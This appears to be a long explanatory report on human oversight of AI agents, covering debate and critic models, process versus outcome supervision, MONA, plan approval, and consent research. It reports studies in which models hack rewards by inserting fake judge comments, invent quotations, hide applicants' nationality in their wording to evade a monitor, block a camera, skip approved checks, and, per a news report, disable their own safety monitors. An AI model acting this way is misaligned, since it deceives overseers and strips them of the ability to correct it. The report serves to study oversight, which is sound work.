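On the easier questions, the second adviser accounted for nearly the whole gain. On the harder ones, it accounted for a little over half.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended tests of debate from hidden texts to mathematics, code, logic and images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer. But according to a later summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone when nothing was hidden from them.

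A judge who hasn't seen the text is unusually easy to help, because a debater can quote the decisive sentence and she then knows what the debater knows. If the judge lacks skill instead, the decisive line may already be in front of her, and a debater who points to it still has to explain why it is wrong. The payment resembles a hidden text, because anyone can compare two account numbers once someone has found the right page. For the office manager, the code change is more like a gap in skill, unless the critic can show her the fault in a form she can recognise, such as a refund that doesn't reduce the balance.

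### Newer experiments test judges who lack skill

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid no information from the judge. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, and the judge, a weaker model, decided whether each solution was right. In some runs, the solver argued for its solution. In others, a critic also looked at the solution and said whether it agreed. The critic was free to say what it believed, as a critic in an approval step should be.

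The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. One written critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked the solutions much less often once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is a better checker than the judge and the judge tests the critic's claims. This is a plausible hypothesis, but the study had only five pairs, and the three successful ones also had the most capable models.

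Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two claims, then chose again after a discussion. In the main debate version, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made three short statements each, and people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

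An accuracy of 57.6 percent is still weak for an approver choosing between two options. If people were equally accurate on good and bad actions, a yes would multiply the odds that an action is bad by 0.424/0.576, or about 0.74. That is worse than the 0.60 that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers achieved with a conventional prompt, though the tasks were very different. Groups did better than individuals, reaching 65.3 percent accuracy after a debate when Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave confident people more weight. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

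With AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance. A company that replaces its human judge with a cheaper model should therefore test that model.

A debater's style can also sway people's verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. They rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit the influence of whatever the reader hears first. On average across the four styles, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. They kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt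 at persuasion might have less effect.

People were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. There were only four stories and the speaking order was fixed within each, so the difference may come partly from the stories rather than the order. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, against 46 percent for those who relied on other things, such as motive. More careful readers may have been more likely to mention physical evidence, but it would still take little effort to ask an approver which document decided the question.

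A second AI may be more useful if it works with the first to find where they disagree than if it simply argues against it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on expert-level questions on which two AI advisers disagreed. Weaker AI judges were right 49.2 percent of the time after an ordinary debate, in which each adviser had to defend its first answer, and 62.1 percent of the time when the advisers could change their minds and looked together for the exact point in dispute. The collaborative method assumes that both advisers are trying to find the truth. If they settle on the same wrong answer, the judge gets no warning, so the method is riskier for an agent that training may have taught to seek approval.

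Debate can also make that training safer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 60 percent of the way through training, it did this almost every time, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the same model as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when software checked the answers directly.

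The critic also learned to win nearly every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate, which suggests that the extra round Elasky and colleagues found useless may help when the judge is weak or the critic has learned to make false claims. Kenton and colleagues could measure these effects because mathematics problems have known answers. They have not tested the method on tasks where nobody can check the answer.

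### What a critic can add to an approval step

A critic mainly makes checking cheaper. In the earlier example, a code change had a 5 percent chance of a defect that would cost $8,000. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a critic correctly identifies the fault in 60 percent of bad changes but also raises a false objection to 20 percent of good ones, and that the reviewer can test any objection in ten minutes for $10. Out of 100 changes, the critic objects to 3 of the 5 bad ones and 19 of the 95 good ones. The reviewer spends $220 on tests and avoids $24,000 in losses. That is $2.20 per change for an expected saving of $240, whereas an hour spent running examples cost $60 and saved $160. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the critic.

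But 19 of the 22 objections are false alarms. If the reviewer gets tired of them and stops running the tests, she loses the whole benefit. If she refuses every change the critic objects to, she turns down 19 good changes to stop 3 bad ones. A change that draws no objection can still be defective, since this critic misses 2 of the 5 defective changes.

A critic can also reveal some hidden facts, if it has access to them. In Hossain and colleagues' example of the invoice rows hidden in report.csv, a critic with the software's full record of the agent's work could point to the step that copied them, and the approver could then open the file to check.

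When a debate is about a forecast, neither debater can show the judge the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. A critic could expose a weak assumption in the agent's forecast for the pricing rule, but the debate would still end in a dispute about what customers will do next year, and the approver would have no document to check the answer against. Irving and colleagues add that when a forecast involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose a plausible outcome for each step even though the sequence as a whole is very unlikely. For example, an agent could forecast slightly good news for the pricing rule in each of twelve months, and the critic might not find a single month it could call false.

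A critic is also useless to an approver who doesn't read what it writes. Someone who approves a one-line request without reading it probably won't read an objection underneath it either. The software can disable the approve button until she has opened the disputed amendment, but it can't make her compare the account numbers.

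## Approve steps and plans instead of finished results

An approver can judge each step as the agent takes it, or judge the plan before the agent starts. She may then catch mistakes that she would miss if she saw only the finished result.

Suppose the office agent has to bill a client for a $1,000 service with a 20 percent discount and 25 percent sales tax. It forgets both the discount and the tax.

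| | Correct working | Agent's working |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| After the discount | $800 | $1,000 |
| After the tax | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The two mistakes cancel, so the total is right, but the bill is still wrong because it doesn't show the $200 in tax that the company owes. If the discount is 10 percent next month, the same working will still give $1,000, but the correct total will be $1,125.

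Under outcome supervision, a developer grades only the final result, so the agent gets full marks for this bill and training strengthens the habits that produced it. If the developer instead grades each step, which is called process supervision, the agent loses marks for leaving out the discount.

### Early experiments with arithmetic

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on grade-school problems. One version of the language model saw five worked examples and then learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. For each version, people then checked the steps in 200 solutions that reached the right answer.

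| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's full solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, with a reward model choosing among its attempts | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's full solutions, with a reward model choosing among its attempts | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Someone who looked only at the final answers would have seen little difference between the first two versions. In one solution, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still got the right answer, 12, for the number of face masks a person uses in two days.

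The figures for wrong steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent would be 7.9 percent if a step counted as wrong only when both raters said so, and 31.7 percent if one rater was enough.

The reward models in the table were trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right. Even so, their scores for individual steps matched people's judgements of those steps 85 percent of the time, but matched the final-answer grades only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where a bad step can improve the result. For example, an agent that manipulates customers may get higher satisfaction ratings.

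*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and a model based on GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels. It scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts at each problem gave a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the 500 test problems.

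The researchers also tested the model on 234 questions from exams too recent for it to have seen. Choosing answers by the step scores got 72.9 percent correct, compared with 63.8 percent for choosing by a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for picking the most common answer.

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so part of that gap could have come from the data. In a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both, step grades still worked better. Final grades also became more useful when the grader marked down right answers that rested on wrong reasoning, so some of the weakness of outcome supervision came from solutions whose mistakes cancelled out.

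Lightman and colleagues saved labour by mostly showing people solutions that their best reward model had rated highly despite their wrong answers. In the smaller experiment, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. A company with few hours for detailed reviews could similarly start with failed work that passed its automatic checks.

### How much a final grade can teach

Labelling every step takes a lot of work. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from final scores doesn't necessarily require vastly more data than learning from step scores. They treat a run's final score as the sum of hidden scores for its steps. Suppose a run with steps A and B scores 5, one with B and C scores 7, and one with A and C scores 6. Then A must score 2, B must score 3 and C must score 4. When there are more runs and the scores are noisy, a program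 can look for the step scores that fit best.

The error in the estimated value of a new agent is then at most roughly proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C/n),

where H is the number of steps in a run and n is the number of runs. C measures how well the data cover the new agent's behaviour. If the new agent takes some step ten times as often as the agent that produced the data, C is at least 10. If it does something the data never contain, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. With C fixed, doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many runs for the same guarantee. Earlier analyses required the data to cover whole sequences of steps, which can be exponentially harder.

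The $1,000 bill doesn't fit this model. Two wrong steps should lower the score, but a grader who checks only the total gives full marks. More data can't reveal a mistake that doesn't affect the final grade. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

Grading an agent's actions can be harder than grading arithmetic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so developers estimate it from the eventual outcome. Jia and colleagues show that this can work well in theory when each step is scored by how much it improves the expected result over what the agent would usually do at that point. But if the agent can manipulate the result, the step scores also reward the manipulation.

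### Reward a step for where it should lead

An agent trained on results can learn to take an early step that makes a later success easier to fake. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a step according to its own reward and all the rewards that come after it:

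r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA strengthens the step according to

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After ordinary training, the model wrote tests that all had the same correct answer, so even a program that always returned that answer would pass. It earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards from the same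 grader but wrote better code, because writing an easy test no longer earned it any reward from the next step. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

The second setting was a loan office. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

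After ordinary training, the model hid the applicant's nationality in its tone. Given two applications identical except for nationality, it wrote that the Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio and that the English one had "very little disposable income". The monitor almost never objected. The researchers discovered this by changing the nationality on applications, which changed the decisions. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

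The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole for a reward of 1. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes for a reward of 2, minus a small penalty for each move. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task. Even with very noisy estimates, though, they could find a planning distance at which the agent finished the task without blocking the camera.

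Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the overseer's approval on a simulated result. For each rewritten application, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the rewrite earned a reward if that decision was right. The model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its rewrites.

Simulated results did help in the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, probably because that simulator never saw the chatbot's conversation, whereas the frozen copy read the model's text. A company can still use results to judge its approvers, but it is dangerous to train the agent on results it can influence.

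MONA lowers performance because it rules out good strategies that people don't understand along with bad ones. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and suggested improving monitoring first. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose mistakes people might not detect.

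MONA also does not address cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers. The agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a useless step will help. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and it cannot do unacceptable harm by itself.

### Why approving each step can fail

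MONA changes how a developer trains an agent, but someone who approves steps while the agent works has to take the agent as it is. Some bad sequences consist entirely of steps that look fine. Suppose the agent asks to copy the customer list into a shared folder so that a colleague can sort it, and two days later asks to give a contractor access to that folder. Both requests are reasonable, but together they give the contractor the customer list. The person who approves the second request may never have seen the first.

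Software can help by checking the steps together. OpenAI describes a monitor that reads an agent's whole run so far for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. For the shared folder, the second request would only need to list what the folder now contains and who put it there.

An approver may also find nothing wrong with an agent's reasons, although something else drove the decision. Uesato and colleagues caution that the steps a language model writes down don't necessarily describe the computation that produced its answer. In the loan office, the rewritten applications gave respectable financial reasons and left out the nationality that had influenced them, so someone reading a single application would have had little reason to object. When the company suspects a hidden influence, it can borrow the researchers' test. If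 the agent ranks three suppliers, the company can swap the suppliers' names, leave their offers unchanged and see whether the ranking changes.

A third difficulty is telling a good step from a plausible one. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20 percent of their step labels, partly because some raters agreed too little with others, even though the raters were judging grade-school arithmetic and could see the correct solution. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that when a learned model grades the steps instead, the model being trained can exploit the grader's flaws without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that such graders typically do poorly on mathematics harder than the standard problem sets.

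Mistaken refusals also add up over a long task. If an approver wrongly refuses only 2 percent of good steps, and her mistakes are independent, a task with 20 good steps has about a 33 percent chance of being wrongly interrupted at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰).

A checker can correctly decide that a solution contains a mistake but point to the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats this as a separate error, which the catch rate doesn't show. An approver who makes this error with the $1,000 bill stops it from going out but sends the agent to fix the wrong line.

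Step approval can also leave people unsure where the work is going. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) describes a tool that had people check an AI's data analysis one step at a time. Participants felt more confident in their checks, and one felt less need to check again because they had inspected every step. But several criticised the tool for not showing what the next step would be.

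### Approve a plan before the work starts

A plan can show on one page that the agent will put the customer list in a folder and then let a contractor open that folder. It also lets the approver object before the agent acts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how they divided decisions between the person and the agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies didn't improve people's success in stopping such actions as much once they were visible. Participants' comments suggested that stepping in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for a decision.

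Plan approval therefore seems to work mainly by preventing problems. An approver who has already agreed to a plan may need a clear signal, such as a pause before a payment, to look again.

Approval rates for plans vary. HULA, a system for writing software, requires an engineer to approve its plan for which files to change. In real use, engineers approved 82 percent of the plans it successfully produced, according to *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), while users of Claude Code refuse 39 percent of plans. As with single actions, neither figure shows whether people refused the right plans.

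Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or moved straight past them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to check the finished code. Another practitioner barely reviewed the finished code because they had already read the plan. If a team combines these habits, the plan reviewer and the code reviewer each rely on the other, and neither checks properly.

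Even a careful reader can miss what a plan leaves out. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Nothing in the plan showed that the agent hadn't looked there.

Waypoint, the tool Felder and colleagues built, makes such gaps easier to see. The agent must list its assumptions and say whether each comes from the code, a named outside source or no evidence. It must also list the sources it couldn't reach, the alternatives it rejected and the checks that will show whether each stage is complete. The developer can reject a single assumption or comment on a single line, and the agent then revises the plan.

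Sixteen people with software experience each planned two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
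| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |

At $60 an hour, the extra ten minutes cost about $10, and part of that time went to the agent's revisions. The additional requests for evidence could easily be worth $10 for a large feature, but probably not for a small fix.

The higher willingness in the last row is harder to interpret. Waypoint made participants more willing to hand over the work, but when they answered three questions about the code and the plan from memory after each session, they did about as well in both conditions. Their greater confidence may still have been justified, since they had asked for more tests. However, the study didn't measure how many faulty plans people would refuse with each tool. Felder and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewing a plausible plan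 increased misplaced trust in the agent.

### The agent may not follow the approved plan

Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap". Things can go wrong when an agent turns a goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions. Approving the plan checks only the first step. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues judged the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, so they didn't check the second.

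Felder and colleagues measured this gap by having agents carry out all 32 approved plans with nobody intervening. They then checked the finished work for 51 commitments that participants had added during their reviews, such as a required behaviour or a test. The agents kept 31 of the 33 commitments in the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 in the ordinary plans. The two groups contained different kinds of commitment, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from Waypoint.

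Six of the seven broken commitments in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small stages. For example, one participant asked the agent to finish by comparing the result with every requirement. The approved plan included this comparison, but the agent never did it. Breaking these commitments is especially bad because an approver may have accepted the rest of the plan expecting the checks to happen.

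Another participant wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one, so the plan called for a shared module to handle them all. The agent created the module but connected only one of those places to it, then made separate changes across 34 files. While carrying out a Waypoint plan, the agent used a method the plan had explicitly ruled out.

The researchers' tests of the features' basic requirements detected none of this. All 32 pieces of work passed, including one that left out the planned web and mobile changes. Another 16 runs in which the agents had no plan also passed. So a company that wants to know whether an agent followed a plan has to compare the work with the plan.

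Felder and colleagues cite a study that found the same gap in a larger sample. Across 16,991 runs, coding agents often departed from the plans they had been told to follow. Good plans helped the agents solve problems, but they did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

An agent can also do something that nobody planned or asked for. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working on ordinary coding jobs had weakened the systems that monitored them. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

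Software can enforce some parts of a plan. If the approved plan says "pay $8,000 to the account ending in 4471", the software can block a payment of any other amount or to any other account. It can also compare the files the agent changed with the files listed in the plan. It can't enforce "improve the billing code without affecting customers", because someone would have to judge whether the agent had complied.

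For those parts, the agent should return evidence for each commitment when it finishes. The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 such checks. The agents could run 161 of these themselves, and they marked all 161 complete and attached a record of each. They left the other 49 for a person. As with the backup of the customer records, the evidence should come from the software, not only from the agent.

Some plans depend on facts that nobody knows at the time of approval. "Find the inactive customers and delete their records" may be a sensible plan, but the list of customers doesn't exist until the agent has searched for them. Approving the plan can authorise the search. The deletion needs a second approval, with the list attached and a count of any customers on it who placed an order in the past year.

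## Why unclear requests are accepted: evidence from consent research

People can approve an AI's request without understanding it. Long before AI agents existed, people were agreeing to privacy policies they hadn't read, installing apps whose permissions they couldn't explain, and clicking past browser security warnings. Researchers have studied these habits since at least 2006, sometimes using data on millions of decisions.

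The claim that people accept more blindly the less they understand could mean either that confusion makes people more likely to say yes, or that it makes their answer depend less on whether the request is a good one. These are different because an approver who refuses most requests at random says yes far less often than one who accepts everything, yet you learn equally little about a request from either one's approval.

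### What makes consent informed

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) states that research ethics commonly requires information, comprehension and voluntariness for consent. An approval request also needs all three.

Information means the approver gets the fact that should decide her answer, such as who owns the bank account that will receive an $8,000 payment. Comprehension means she knows what that fact implies. An office manager who sees the full text of a shell command has the information but may not know what the command will do.

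Approval is voluntary when the approver can realistically refuse. At the time of *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), Android users had to accept every permission an app requested or go without the app. An approver is in the same position if an agent combines a harmless action and a doubtful one in a single request. The screen's design can also push her towards one answer. *Accepting cookies* (Papenmeier, Halama and Reichert, 2025) treats the effort of reaching an option and the highlighting of a button as influences separate from what a person wants.

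Ma and colleagues point out that European data protection law requires companies to prove that a person consented, but not that the person understood the specific terms. Most approval logs likewise record only a click, so they don't show whether the person understood the request.

### People agree whether or not they understand

Ma and colleagues had 293 parents imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent went through the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, took a six-question quiz on it and decided whether to consent. A parent needed five right answers to pass.

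In three of the designs, parents could consent whatever their score. Of the 32 parents who passed, 31 consented, as did 107 of the 110 who failed. The app's makers therefore could not tell from a parent's agreement whether the parent had understood the policy.

The parents who failed might have agreed even if they had understood the policy. Every parent saw the same one, and if it was reasonable, a parent who understood it perfectly should also have said yes. To find out whether understanding helps people refuse, researchers would have to give some parents a harmless policy and others a harmful one.

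The experiment does show how hard it is to make people understand. People who saw the policy as plain text typically spent ten seconds on it, and only 17 percent passed. Highlighting the important terms raised this to 19 percent. Adding a slide show that repeated the terms in simpler language produced the best result, 42 percent, but the groups were so small that even this gain over plain text could be chance. Three of the designs let parents who failed review the material and try again. Of these 113 parents, 75 improved their score, but only 29 passed.

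Medical researchers must explain a trial to the people who join it, but participants often understand only part of it. The review *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (2015) combined many earlier studies. About 76 percent of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 67 percent understood the risks and side effects, but only 55 percent could name at least one risk. A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (2021), found that only a small minority clearly understood everything they had agreed to. Both reviews covered people who had joined a trial, so they can't show whether those who declined had understood more.

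Android users did much worse. Felt and colleagues asked 302 of them what three randomly chosen permissions allowed an app to do, and eight got all three completely right. Many made mistakes because they relied on the large category headings. For example, the permission to "directly call phone numbers" appeared under "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card as thought it let the app place calls.

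People also had trouble working out what a permission did not cover. In interviews, the researchers asked 25 users whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Of the 21 people whose app could not do this, eleven thought it could, including one who had some experience writing Android apps but didn't know whether sending texts required a separate permission. Similarly, when an agent asks for permission to "update customer records", an approver can't tell whether this includes deleting them unless she knows what other permissions exist.

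Confused people did not always say yes, however. Five of the 25 could describe a time they had decided against an app because of its permissions. One of those five couldn't correctly describe any of the permissions the researchers asked about, and another correctly described two out of seven.

### Some people never read the request

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service allowed it to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses.

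The demand for a child was not hard to understand, but few people read it, and plainer wording would not have helped people who never saw the clauses. About three quarters of participants skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join". Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it takes about 30 minutes to read. Readers of the terms of service spent an average of 51 seconds on a text that takes 16 minutes. In a summary for Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) explains that participants saw the policies as a nuisance on the way to something they wanted to do.

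People who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms of service, so length may have contributed to the lack of interest. Few people would spend 46 minutes reading before joining a social network, and it is hard to call that careless.

Felt and colleagues found the same lack of attention on Android. When they watched 24 people install an app, four looked at the permissions. Ten knew the list existed but didn't look, and the other ten didn't know about it. If an approver behaves like this, the company first has to put the decisive fact in the part of the request she reads.

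A link to further details does little to clarify an unclear request, because few people open it. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted what people did when Chrome and Firefox warned them about a website. People clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Nobody in the sample opened "Technical Details" on Firefox's version, which appeared almost 11,000 times.

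### Changing how a request looks

In *Trained to accept* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in twelve versions that differed in wording and appearance. People agreed more often the more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement. They agreed less often when the wording was polite or the button labels stressed that the choice was voluntary. The researchers think people had seen so many licence agreements that they accepted anything resembling one without thinking.

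This experiment varied how familiar the dialog looked, not how hard it was to understand. People could therefore approve even a clear request automatically if its dialog looks like hundreds of others they have seen.

The number of options also affects whether people accept. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues tested different cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. More people accepted tracking when the notice offered a yes or no than when they had to choose by category or by company. That could be because they learned more from the longer list, or because accepting everything took more clicks.

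An experiment at Google separated the effect of a warning's wording from the effect of its design. Chrome warns users when it can't confirm that a connection is secure. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the website is just badly configured. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, replaced a text full of technical terms, written at about an eleventh-grade reading level, with one for sixth or seventh graders. They also tried a new design, with a bright blue button for leaving the site and the link for continuing hidden behind the word "Advanced". They randomly assigned users of test versions of Chrome to one of four warnings.

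| Text | Design | Warnings people heeded |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | 30.9% |
| new | old | 32.1% |
| new | new, grey background | 58.3% |
| new | new, yellow background | 53.3% |

The simpler text made almost no difference by itself, while the new design nearly doubled the share of warnings people heeded. This counts against the idea that people click past warnings mainly because the wording confuses them, but it isn't a strong test. In a separate survey, the researchers asked a two-choice question about what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The new text raised the share of correct answers from 38 to 49 percent, which is still no better than guessing, so the results don't show how people would respond to a warning they understood.

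The new design made people more cautious, but the researchers couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks. If people heeded 58 percent of the warnings about real attacks and 58 percent of the false alarms, their decision to continue was no better evidence that a site was safe than before. This may not matter much for a browser, because leaving a harmless website is usually a minor inconvenience.

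### People use a reason they can see

Akhawe and Felt studied 25.4 million browser warnings and found that users heeded many of them. Firefox users ignored 7.2 percent of warnings about sites that spread malicious software, while Chrome users ignored 70.2 percent of warnings about insecure connections. This difference may partly reflect good judgement, because the malicious-software warnings were almost always right and many of the connection warnings were false alarms.

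Firefox users ignored 33.0 percent of warnings about insecure connections, less than half the rate for Chrome users. Design probably explains some of this gap, but part of it arose because Chrome warned users on every visit to a site, while Firefox normally remembered their decision to trust it. Suppose someone heeds the warning for one suspicious site and never returns, but visits another nine times. That person would ignore one of two warnings in Firefox (50 percent) and nine of ten in Chrome (90 percent).

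The most useful comparison for approval requests is between how Chrome and Firefox showed the reason for a security warning. Chrome gave the reason in the main text, and people's decisions varied with it. They continued in 82 percent of cases when an unknown organisation had issued the site's security certificate, but in only 57 percent when the certificate had expired. Firefox gave the reason in a second window, which people saw only after choosing to make an exception for the site. In that window, they went ahead 80 to 88 percent of the time for each of the common errors.

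This suggests that people take a reason into account if they see it before they have decided. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. People who reached Firefox's second window had already decided to continue, so they were less likely to change their minds. Chrome's users also saw the unknown-issuer error most often, and they may have become used to it.

### More information can make people worse at spotting mistakes

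Understanding may not reliably make people careful. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, ignored 35 percent of Firefox's warnings about fraudulent websites, compared with 9 percent for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against that kind of fraud. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill may make people more willing to take risks. But they did not measure skill directly, and Linux users ignored fewer of Chrome's warnings about malicious software than Windows users did.

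A more serious problem is that explaining an AI's advice can make people less likely to catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Those who could see how the model calculated its prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who couldn't, perhaps because they had too much to look at. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

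In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted path did help people reject wrong answers, but it made every mistake visible. The same path described in words didn't help. An explanation that looks equally convincing for right and wrong answers gives people another reason to say yes without helping them decide when to refuse.

A paragraph on why the company needs the supplier would be this sort of explanation for the $8,000 payment, since it would be just as convincing if the account belonged to a fraudster. Showing the account number from the invoice beside the one in the signed contract would let the approver see any mismatch.

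### The form of the claim that survives

Few of these studies changed how clear a request was and left everything else alone.

| Evidence | Did the researchers vary clarity at random? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, privacy policy | Yes, but nearly everyone free to consent did | Agreement is poor evidence of understanding |
| Reviews of medical consent | No | People often agree with partial understanding |
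| Felt and colleagues, Android | No | Poor understanding and lack of attention occur together |
| Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, NameDrop | No | People skip terms that don't interest them |
| *Trained to accept* | No, they varied wording and appearance | A familiar look encourages a yes |
| *(Un)informed Consent* | Only together with the effort of choosing | A plain yes or no gets more acceptance |
| Akhawe and Felt, browser warnings | No | Decisions vary with a reason people can see |
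| Felt and colleagues, Chrome | Yes, though few people understood either text | Design can change the answer without understanding |
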